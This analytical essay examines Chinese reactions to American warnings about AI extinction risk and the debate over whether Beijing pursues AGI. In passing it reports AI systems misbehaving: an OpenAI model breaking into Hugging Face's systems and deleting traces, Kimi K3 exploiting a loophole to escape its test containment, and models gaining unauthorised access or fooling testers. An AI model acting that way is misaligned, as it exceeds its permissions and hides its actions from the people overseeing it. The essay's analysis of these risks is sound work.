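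The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid in the People's Daily group, at first reported such warnings without scorn. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translates the opening of the Global Times article, which Guangming Online carried on September 10. According to the opening, three Anthropic researchers fear AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade, and the technology is advancing far faster than expected.

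Two days later Amodei published his essay. He wanted cooperation with China on pacing AI, but he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

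The Global Times changed its tone the next day. Its commentary, which Beijing Daily reposted as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Taking aim at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"), accused Amodei of wanting to choke off China's supplies first and negotiate afterwards. But it also said that rapid progress in AI had brought safety risks and a crisis of technology escaping control, which were problems for all of humanity. The Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) leaves out that concession, but includes a related claim that excluding China would make loss of control more likely.

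When a reporter asked about the essay on September 14, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, takes this to mean that Beijing was dismissing some of the warnings about AI. In the Global Times, Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, instead treats Guo's words as an answer to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security, which would mean Guo was objecting to fear of China. His words fit both readings, so they are poor evidence that Beijing rejects the risk of extinction.

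State media later published attacks on doomsday talk itself. On September 23, Huanqiu, the Global Times' Chinese website, ran *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (2026) ("UN experts refute AI 'doomsday theory'"). The headline overstates the article's opening, in which several members of a UN scientific panel, including a Google DeepMind executive, call such language inadvisable but do not refute the risk.

### AI without real intelligence

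Fang Shimin, a science writer known in China for exposing academic fraud, rejects the extinction scenario. In *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How great will the danger of AI really be?"), published on October 2, 2026, he says that people who expect a superintelligence to wipe out humanity have read too much science fiction. He thinks current AI has no real intelligence, let alone the makings of a superintelligence.

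This view has a reasonable basis, since a program trained on human writing can sound as if it has desires without having any, and people who mistake imitation for a mind may fear the wrong things. Zeng Yi shares this premise but is more worried by it, because he thinks people will trust such systems too much.

Fang then describes a danger that is hard to reconcile with his dismissal. AI can now write code, including its own, and the large companies are working towards recursive self-improvement. They have not achieved this yet, because people still have to supply judgement. If they succeed, he thinks the models could get out of control and cause major disasters, which he considers increasingly likely. His example is an OpenAI model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and deleted the traces. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it.

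Huang Tiejun and his co-authors feared much of this in 2021. If Fang is right that today's AI lacks "real" intelligence, the OpenAI model did its damage without it, so whether AI has it makes little difference. A disaster might still fall well short of extinction, but that depends on how far self-improvement can go, and the shortcomings of current models are weak evidence of that.

### A government that can pull the plug

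In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo of The New York Times describes another kind of confidence, writing that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by moving to "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and haul in those responsible". Because this is a journalist's account of how Beijing might respond, it is weaker evidence than an argument signed by a Chinese author would be. It would fit a government that worries mainly about what people do with AI, which is the concern suggested by Chen Yixin's September essay, as cited in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

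The Chinese state certainly has the means. It controls the telecommunications networks, and after riots in Xinjiang in 2009 it cut the region off from most of the internet for about ten months. The filing rules and the Manus case show that it also has power over AI companies and their executives. Developers who expect to be held personally responsible for an accident have a strong reason to prevent one.

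But officials can only switch off a system if they notice the problem in time and know where it is running. OpenAI did not notice what its model had done to Hugging Face. Location is a particular problem for China because its companies often publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, for anyone to download. Hu (2026) boasts in *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* ("Who is the real 'supervillain' of global AI?"), published in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, that Chinese models handle more than 60 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, an American platform that gives users access to many models. A blackout in China would not stop copies running on foreign computers, and Beijing could not unplug an American system.

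Guanchao (2026), an essayist writing under a pen name, argues in *别只问AI会不会毁灭人类* ("Don't just ask whether AI will destroy humanity") that a person who clicks "approve" has not really decided anything if an AI system defined the problem, filtered the information and wrote the options. The first ability people lose is the ability to say no to the system, and they hardly notice losing it. An official with a working off switch might never see a reason to use it, because AI wrote the reports the official reads.

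The government's experts seem less confident than Kuo's imagined response suggests. According to Thorbecke, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance over whether it could exceed human control.

### Chinese models that are too weak to be dangerous

On September 17, at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai, a reporter asked Eric Xu, the company's rotating chairman, about the American calls to slow down. According to IT Home, which cites the record Huawei later published, Xu said that most Chinese models are open-source, so their progress is fairly visible. He added that American companies have more computing power, and perhaps only they know how sophisticated their models are. People in China, he said, may therefore feel the risks less.

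Xu concluded that Chinese developers should "speed up their pace" until they can feel the risks too, and thought they might then come to share the Americans' feelings. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) takes the quoted English wording from Reuters. Xu also wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its risks. He doesn't deny the danger, but says that Chinese companies aren't yet in a position to judge it.

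His premise is plausible. According to Stan, Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told The Wall Street Journal that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. Some abilities appear only in stronger models, so Chinese engineers may never have watched a model fool its testers. If they haven't, their calm is weak evidence about whether the Americans are right to worry.

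His conclusion is harder to accept. Chinese developers can learn about a danger without experiencing it, because American companies have published accounts of several incidents. Waiting until the danger is obvious also leaves less time to prepare. And Huawei makes AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese developers sped up.

The lag is also short. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, which would give Chinese developers less than a year before they met the same problems. Some of these problems have already appeared. Thorbecke reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in the closed environment meant to contain it during cybersecurity testing in 2026, and that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek warned in a co-written paper that the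 behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". These examples undermine the idea that Chinese companies have to catch up before they can see anything worrying, though they are not evidence that extinction is near.

### Warnings that serve American interests

The fullest Chinese case against the people giving the warnings came three months before Amodei's essay. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic said in a report that AI might be designing and training its own successors within two years, and called for leading laboratories to slow down or pause together. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had confidentially filed to go public three days earlier. Investors had just valued it at $965 billion.

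The Fudan analysis argues that a reputation for safety sets Anthropic apart from its rivals and helps to justify that price. Anthropic's evidence of danger also works as advertising. For example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged, which may alarm regulators but also impress investors. A pause would make it harder for new companies to catch up. Five days after calling for a pause, Anthropic released two more advanced models.

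The analysis also gives reasons to doubt that a pause could work. Inspectors would find it harder to detect a company secretly training a model in a private data centre than to find a missile silo. An agreement among the leading laboratories would not cover thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers, and models might advance by several generations while diplomats negotiated. Someone who fully believed in the danger could raise all of these serious objections to a treaty.

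Commercial motives explain less about AI companies' warnings than they seem to. Fang quotes the head of Hugging Face, who compared AI companies warning about AI to an air-conditioner salesman talking about global warming. But the climate is warming whatever the salesman's motives are, and a company that profits from a warning may still be right. A share sale also doesn't easily explain why Coxon gave up his job, or why more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the American government for rules to slow development.

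This suspicion isn't especially Chinese, either. Most of the critics in the Fudan analysis work in the United States, including David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Altman endorsed Amodei's essay in September.

The geopolitical charge is more distinctively Chinese and better supported. Hu describes American limits on powerful models as "America First" in the name of safety. In June the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the biggest AI risk for America was that China might lead. According to a Reuters report that Chen cites, Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead. So the Global Times was right that he wants China to stay behind, but he can fear China and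 still sincerely fear losing control of AI.

In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Chinese experts tell the Global Times that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. No American policy on the pace of AI could disprove this version of the charge, because either choice would be taken as a sign of bad faith.

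Most of these critics object to who is giving the warning but don't deny the risk. Hu ends by asking the two countries to manage AI's dangers together. Chen lists four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and argues that winning the race would not remove such risks. Xin Qiang of Fudan University complains in the same article that America's preoccupation with China is pushing aside safety and "long-term risks". Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster demanded stricter treatment of American companies. Before any substantive talks, it wanted proof that they all face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

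A newspaper can easily call a risk shared, and none of these writers proposes that China slow down. Still, only some of their objections would apply if a Chinese scientist gave the same warning. Fang would reject it anyway, because he thinks extinction is fantasy whoever predicts it. The Global Times complained mainly about chips and American dominance, so its main objection would not apply. China Daily had been willing to print Zeng's case for slowing down, and Zeng had not asked anyone to cut off China's chips.

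### Does Chinese philosophy make people less afraid?

Another explanation for Chinese scepticism is cultural. Kuo contrasts Western visions of apocalypse with a Chinese view of AI as part of nature. If this is right, being raised on ideas of harmony instead of stories of judgement day leads people to expect that they will live alongside a powerful new being rather than be destroyed by it.

Wang Yiwei, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, comes close to saying this in Suo (2026), *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”* ("Former US defence official hypes the 'China AI threat'"). He quotes a classical line about all things growing together without harming one another, says some Americans can't understand it, and suggests the two countries may differ over what AI essentially is. But he is responding to an American article about Chinese cyberattacks, so the harmony he means is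 at least partly between countries, and his remarks are weak evidence of whether he fears AI. He also says China should face up to the security risks of open-source models.

Guanchao makes a better case. It argues that AI grew out of human knowledge, writing and institutions, and that people are already merging with it. People who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down both mistakenly imagine it as an outsider, a horse to tame or a beast to keep chained. The essay says that talk of extinction puts too much weight on a sudden, dramatic break. But it also says that people can't rely on controlling such a technology, and that they could gradually lose their say over where civilisation goes. If that loss were permanent, it would be an existential risk even if nobody died. Guanchao also accepts that AI's builders are sincere when they say it could kill everyone.

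Quotations like these can't show that philosophy causes the difference in attitudes, and there are counterexamples. Zhao Tingyang, who built his political theory on the classical idea of tianxia, treated superintelligence as an existential risk in 2018. Zeng talks hopefully about humans, animals and AI living together, but he is among the most worried scientists in China. In America, Trump and Huang both dismiss the warnings.

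Fang offers a simpler explanation in *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑* ("The idiotic logic of China's AI Great Leap Forward", 2026). He says that people at every level in China are wildly enthusiastic about AI because they want to make money and overtake America. He cites a vice-dean of Peking University's AI school who promised that China would win within three to five years, partly because the central leadership directs the whole country's effort. Zeng and others have argued publicly for years about whether AI might destroy humanity, so Fang overstates his case when he claims that China would never allow such a debate. Still, money, patriotism and official encouragement could produce much of the optimism without any influence from the classics. Surveys of students and researchers test the cultural theory better than lines from ancient texts do.

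## The dispute over whether China is pursuing AGI

Foreign analysts disagree about whether China is trying to build AGI. Some believe that Beijing wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices and gives little thought to AGI. Others believe that AGI has become part of state strategy and that using AI across the economy is one way to reach it.

In early 2025 ChinaTalk published a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic on this question, and concluded that the Skeptic had the better case, especially about the government. It counted people as "AGI-pilled" only if they expected AI to surpass humans at essentially all relevant cognitive work within years, not decades, and thought this justified large-scale investment. Huang Tiejun, who expects AGI around 2045, would probably not meet that standard.

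### The case that China has other priorities

Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every safety incident and solved mathematical problem into a story about how close AGI is. He said China's leaders look at new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". In his account, they haven't rejected AGI, but they have never organised their thinking around it.

Most of China's influential policy advisers were also unconvinced that AGI was imminent, according to *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, a September 2025 article in The Wire China by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher. The advisers thought current methods were a promising step but probably not enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and thought it unclear whether China's leaders even wanted AGI. They argued that the real race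 was between American companies, which used fear of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh has acknowledged elsewhere that he has no view into China's defence sector, so he could have missed a secret programme.

The public programmes have been small. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that an earlier "AI megaproject" spent only $300 million, spread over dozens of research projects. After the Politburo mentioned 通用人工智能 in 2023, the industry ministry made it a focus of a funding round and grouped it with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The data centres the ministry described would have just 1,024 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

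Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, offers three reasons why Beijing doesn't share Washington's preoccupation with AGI. People in China are less sure that today's methods lead to AGI. They also tend to doubt that the first country to reach it would win for good, because Chinese companies have often caught up after others showed that a technology worked. Finally, policymakers treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and no country "won" the internet. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, writes that Beijing ranks AI above such technologies, as "unlike any other general-purpose technology."

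Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, quotes a ChinaTalk report that most delegates at the 2024 meeting of China's national legislature saw AGI as a distant goal, detached from the country's economic reality. Some delegates had cheered for an AGI moonshot the year before. But delegates have little power over policy, and the meeting took place before DeepSeek's success in early 2025.

### The case that AGI is part of state strategy

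*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) makes the fullest case that China is pursuing AGI. Matthew Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that the party never chose between AGI and adoption. In his view, adoption brings in money and keeps the party legitimate, breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology, and each helps the other. If he is right, the long lists of industries in Chinese policy documents are not evidence against the pursuit of AGI.

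Some of his evidence comes from government programs. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded by Song-Chun Zhu, who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute's task was to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 Beijing published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through brain-inspired systems and robots. Anhui province drew up a three-year plan for general AI, with subsidies for winning projects that settled there. In April 2025 Shanghai listed several subfields of AGI in a call for research.

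An institute with staff and a budget is better evidence that China is pursuing AGI than a phrase in a speech. But local governments have good reason to describe ordinary programmes in fashionable terms. Chan finds that the Beijing measures offer the same support for computing, data and models as any other AI policy, and that they seem to use the terms AI and AGI almost interchangeably.

CSET's analysts looked at research instead of policy, examining Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. They found that most dealt with routine applications but that a significant body of work concerned precursors to AGI, and concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine. The papers are good evidence about researchers but weaker evidence about leaders, because work on a precursor can also have ordinary uses, and governments fund plenty of research that they don't base a strategy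 on.

CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* also gives a reason why judging China by American standards could miss an effort to build AGI. It describes general AI as a "state-sponsored goal" that China pursues through several kinds of research at once, while America relies heavily on language models. A government that doubted language models would spend less on the huge data centres they need, even if it badly wanted AGI. So the technical doubts that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report don't show a lack of interest in AGI.

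Some advisers also sound less doubtful. According to ChinaTalk's Believer, Gao Wen wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI".

### What the official documents say

Both sides rely mostly on the same few documents. The oldest is the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017. Its best-known goal was to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. CSET's analysts say the plan announced China's intent to create AGI.

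The wording gives that claim little support. According to Chan, the plan mentions 通用人工智能 only once, in passing, as part of a longer phrase about mathematical models. Johnson translates the phrase as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) has "data-driven common AI data models and theories", which sounds far less ambitious. The Chinese allows either reading, because "general" may describe the intelligence or the models. Johnson also cites the plan's call for AI with strong generalisation capabilities. In machine learning, generalisation usually just means performing well on data not seen in training, which narrow systems also need to do.

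Other passages in the plan are more ambitious. It calls for research on brain-inspired computing, and on combinations of people and machines whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It opens by saying that AI will "profoundly change human society and life and change the world". The Carnegie Endowment finds that leaders at the time understood AI mainly through specific uses, such as surveillance and industrial automation, and not as a transformative technology. That may well be how they used AI in practice, but the plan at least shows that the state was willing to say in 2017 that AI would be transformative.

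In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo said that China should pay attention to the development of 通用人工智能, build an environment for innovation and take care to prevent risks. Jiang and Feng of the South China Morning Post reported that this was the first Politburo statement to mention AGI. Chan and ChinaTalk's Skeptic both play the statement down, saying that a later People's Daily article used 通用人工智能 to mean general-purpose AI, as opposed to systems built for one task.

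But the passage Chan quotes from the article doesn't fit that reading very well. It says general AI is "also known as strong AI", the older term for AGI, and can draw inferences as people do. The article's example is modest: a system that combines text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to new tasks. The Skeptic also notes that the article placed the technology in its "early stages". The article seems to describe something close to AGI but short of superintelligence, and still some way off.

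Xi's next major statement came at the Politburo study session of April 2025. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he wanted China to mobilise resources nationwide and "prioritize practical application". Rinehart takes the session as evidence that Beijing prefers adopting AI to pursuing AGI. Johnson quotes Xi's call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and reads it as a tacit endorsement of the view that AGI is attainable. But Xi did not mention AGI, according to Chan, and almost any ambitious speech about AI could be read that way.

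The State Council published its AI+ plan that August. It aims for new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) overstates the second target, describing it as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy. Chongqing's AI plan for 2026 to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (Chongqing Municipal Government, 2026), uses the same figure for the spread of devices and agents. China could meet such a target with AI phones and office assistants, without building AGI.

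Johnson nevertheless says that the AI+ plan "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark of modernisation, although, as Chan points out, the plan does not directly mention AGI. Johnson reaches this conclusion partly by counting agents and large general-purpose models as AGI, but the 2026 Five-Year Plan treats general-purpose models as separate from AGI. The AI+ plan is much better evidence of belief in transformative AI than of a pursuit of AGI. It predicts that AI will bring a "revolutionary leap in productive forces" and change relations of production, which is about as large a change as an official document in a Marxist state can predict.

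In an essay published in February 2026, Chan argued that official texts using 通用人工智能 seemed to mean general-purpose AI. The Five-Year Plan weakened that part of his essay a month later. *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, says China will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". This is only a translation, but Xinhua could easily have chosen a milder phrase.

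In Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer calls the plan's clause on AGI the first explicit reference to it in a major national policy document. She thinks the word "explore" suggests that Beijing isn't convinced that scaling up current methods is the only route to AGI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) also finds no near-term timeline in the wording and no confidence in any one path. The clause takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. Still, a participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out that five-year plans usually influence which provincial leaders win promotion, so even a short clause can direct money.

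### Different questions

Johnson and Chan disagree less than their titles suggest. Johnson mainly argues that AGI is one of the state's goals, while Chan mainly argues that the state isn't racing towards it. Both can be right, since a government can fund AGI research for decades without expecting results soon, as many governments have done with nuclear fusion. The Five-Year Plan supports both claims.

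Johnson infers too much about the state from what companies do and say. He writes that DeepSeek's model and a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is certain show that the party-state "now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary", but they show only what two companies were doing and saying. Chan instead uses similar statements to distinguish the state from companies, arguing that the state's relative silence needs explaining because founders talk openly and often about AGI.

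Others make the reverse mistake and treat government policy as evidence about companies. Thompson writes that several AI experts long described China's government and laboratories alike as "not AGI-pilled", but are now less certain. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told him that Chinese firms are more convinced of AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people believe. Chorzempa cited the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot, and companies that discuss self-improvement on earnings calls, but called himself an outlier. Qian similarly complains that Western observers tend to treat DeepSeek as the only Chinese laboratory focused on AGI.

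Even Chan's emphasis varies. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, also from 2026, he says that Chinese companies discuss AGI as a turning point in history less than American ones do, with exceptions such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The two pieces are compatible if a company can aim for AGI without expecting it to be a turning point in history.

### Spending and mobilisation

Both sides cite money as evidence because it is harder to fake than enthusiasm. The table gives the yearly figures that ChinaTalk compared in early 2025. Not all of the money is for AGI, or even for AI.

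| Investor | Type | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, three-year plan | Chinese company | $17.5 billion |
| Bank of China, five-year plan | Chinese state bank | $28 billion |
| Google, 2024 | American company | $52.6 billion |
| Microsoft, 2024 | American company | $75.6 billion |
| Amazon, 2024 | American company | $77.8 billion |
| Stargate, intended | American private project | $100 billion |

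The American figures have since grown much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced a combined $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. The Bank of China's funding looks like the closest thing to a state bet on AI, but the Skeptic notes that it also covers robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-flying aircraft, and that state banks are risk-averse.

The gap is real, but it is mostly between companies, since the American money in the table is private. Washington has no Manhattan Project for AGI either, so China's lack of one doesn't by itself show that Beijing cares less. Some Chinese investors also held back for a while because they doubted AGI themselves, not because the government did. ChinaTalk quotes Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a well-known venture capitalist who once called believers in AGI "delusional". In February 2025 he said that DeepSeek was "almost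 making me believe" in it.

Low spending has causes other than disbelief in AGI. American export controls, for example, limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centres that often stood partly idle. The Skeptic infers that nobody with money believed in AGI enough to bring the chips together. That was reasonable in early 2025, though poor coordination between provinces and companies could produce the same waste.

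Lower spending is also compatible with pursuing AGI, because a company that is sure AGI is coming could let Americans pay to develop the methods and then copy them. VandeHei reports a consensus that Chinese models are about half a year behind the best American ones, on a fraction of the investment. Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to problems of safety and control. Chan quotes Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, as saying in early 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly replicate a technical approach once someone has shown that it works.

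Chan argues that if the Chinese state were racing to build AGI, it would import as many advanced American chips as possible, bring computing power under central control, and keep its best models secret. When he wrote, it was doing none of these. It limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, even after Washington had relaxed its export controls. Its national computing network was a long-term effort to make better use of scattered data centres, and there was no sign that the state was taking over those of Alibaba or Tencent. It also promoted open-source models.

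The chip decision is the sceptics' best evidence, because Beijing chose to forgo computing power it could have had. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would be very unlikely to do that, but one that expected a fifteen-year contest might, since it would need its own chips by the end. The decision is therefore strong evidence that Beijing doesn't believe AGI is near, but only weak evidence that it doesn't believe in AGI at all.

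The open-source evidence has since become less clear. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says that laboratory leaders reported no government pressure to close their models. But public reporting at the time indicated that Beijing was considering limits on exports of the most advanced models. Such limits would suggest that officials had begun to see these models as strategic assets, though officials could see them that way without having AGI in mind.

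### Disbelief inferred from applications and rules

Much of the case that China's leaders don't believe in AGI rests on inference, because they have said so little about it. Observers often infer disbelief from the leaders' focus on applications. Rinehart contrasts American concern with AGI and Chinese concern with adoption, based largely on a Politburo readout that is mostly about industry, data and training. The readout is good evidence of the leaders' priorities but weaker evidence of disbelief, since a leader who expected AGI in 2040 would also want better factories in 2026.

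The inference is weaker still if applications are supposed to lead to AGI. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* finds that China is embracing robots and other AI with a physical body both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* makes the same argument about a whole city, where exposing AI to real-world problems is meant to help make it more general. A subsidy for robots therefore doesn't show whether the official behind it cares about commercial goals, AGI or both.

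The other inference is based on regulation. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for the internet regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence before releasing it to the public. ChinaTalk's Skeptic took this as evidence that the government was willing to slow AI down for the sake of control and social stability, and was therefore not racing. VandeHei, too, contrasts a China "obsessed with state control and adoption" with an America determined to reach superintelligence first. Yet he also says that both countries believe whoever has the most powerful AI will win the coming decades economically and militarily. A government that believed this would not consider AI a minor tool.

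The licensing rules delayed a chatbot's public release but did not stop Baidu from training the next one. The Believer replied more generally that caution "doesn't equal not believing in AGI", and that people who didn't believe in truly transformative AI would have no reason to fear extinction from it.

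## What fear of extinction implies about belief in AGI, and what caution does not

In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, the Believer claims that fear of extinction presupposes belief in transformative AI. This inference is strong when the fear is of AGI itself. Inferring disbelief from strict licensing is much weaker, because a government has many reasons to regulate chatbots whatever it thinks about AGI.

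### From fear to belief

The Believer's argument is easier to check in steps:

1. A person thinks there is some chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe this person has in mind can happen only if someone builds AGI.
3. The chance of the catastrophe therefore equals the chance of AGI multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives.
4. The chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives cannot exceed 100 percent.
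5. So the person must think AGI at least as likely as the catastrophe.

The probability of a catastrophe from AGI, P(X), equals the probability of AGI, P(A), times the probability of the catastrophe given AGI, P(X | A). Since P(X | A) is at most 1, P(X) can't be greater than P(A).

Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AGI at 5 percent must put the chance of AGI at 5 percent or more. The two numbers would be equal only if they were sure that AGI would kill everyone. If they think AGI would lead to extinction one time in ten, they must put the chance of AGI at 50 percent, because a tenth of 50 percent is 5 percent.

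| Chance of extinction if AGI arrives | Chance of AGI implied by a 5 percent extinction risk |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 5 percent |
| 50 percent | 10 percent |
| 20 percent | 25 percent |
| 10 percent | 50 percent |
| 5 percent | 100 percent |

If two people are equally afraid of extinction from AGI, the one with more faith in safety measures must be more confident that AGI is coming. Scientists like Andrew Yao worry about existential risks but expect AI to improve people's lives if people govern it well. Their fear therefore implies a stronger belief in AGI than the same fear would in someone who doubts that AI can be governed well.

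In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. He gave a 65 percent chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it. He gave an 80 percent chance that there would be strong incentives to build them, and a 40 percent chance that making them safe would be much harder than making dangerous ones that people would still want to use. He gave a 65 percent chance that some of them would seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage, a 40 percent chance that this would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power, and a 95 percent chance that such a loss would be an existential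 catastrophe. The product is about 5 percent.

Carlsmith thus considered the technology about thirteen times as likely as the catastrophe he feared from it. A reader could infer from the 5 percent alone that he gave such systems at least that much chance, but not that he thought they would probably be possible. He offered the numbers as unstable guesses, and a year later he raised the 5 percent to more than 10 percent.

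The best-known warnings from Yao and Zeng Yi don't include a percentage, and a percentage might not help much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating the risk, and that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human power. Even without a number, someone who takes the risk seriously can't think AGI is impossible. But a 1 percent chance of extinction is frightening enough to justify a public warning, and it requires only a 1 percent chance of AGI, so fear alone can't show that a scientist expects AGI to arrive.

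### What fear leaves open

The second step of the argument fails if weaker AI could cause the catastrophe. A terrorist might use a specialised biological model to design a pathogen, for example, and the model would need no general intelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about its own sums. It separates existential outcomes that follow a specified AI catastrophe from those that don't, such as a gradual loss of human power, and it warns against leaving out the second group without explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. Applied to AGI, the full equation is:

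P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A)

If someone puts the total risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent and attributes 2 points of it to weaker AI in a world without AGI, the other 3 points imply only that they give AGI at least a 3 percent chance. If they attribute all 5 points to weaker AI in such a world, their fear implies nothing about whether they expect AGI.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. In an accumulative disaster, many smaller harms would pile up until society could no longer recover, and ordinary AI might cause much of the damage. Even Carlsmith's argument doesn't strictly require AGI, since the AI systems he describes only have to outperform humans at some important tasks. The Believer's term "truly transformative AI" is a better choice because it is broader, but a model might help start a deadly pandemic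 without having transformed anything beforehand.

How strongly a scientist's fear suggests belief in AGI depends on the danger they describe. In a 2024 interview quoted by MIRI, Zeng speaks of what will happen "when artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence emerges", so his fear clearly depends on AGI or superintelligence arriving. The London declaration that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed in 2026 was mostly about cyberattacks and biological misuse in the near future, so it is much weaker evidence that they believe in AGI. The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 refers only to "AI", so a signature on it could reflect either kind of fear.

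A survey outside China suggests that many experts worry about AI without having AGI in mind. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 42 percent agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". These figures add up to 119 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19 percent agreed with both statements. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes short of extinction. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part.

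Someone can fear extinction from AGI without believing that AGI is near. A person who sees a 5 percent risk of extinction from AGI by 2100 must give AGI at least a 5 percent chance of arriving by then, but could still think it won't arrive before 2090. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 warned of existential risks "within our lifetimes". A signatory who thinks such risks require AGI must accept that it could arrive within that time, but need not expect it by 2030.

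Fear of extinction also doesn't imply a belief that language models will lead to AGI. Only 27 percent of Field's experts agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, so at least half of them wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe but did not agree with this. A Chinese professor who calls language models a dead end may still fear the AI systems that come after them.

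### Belief without fear

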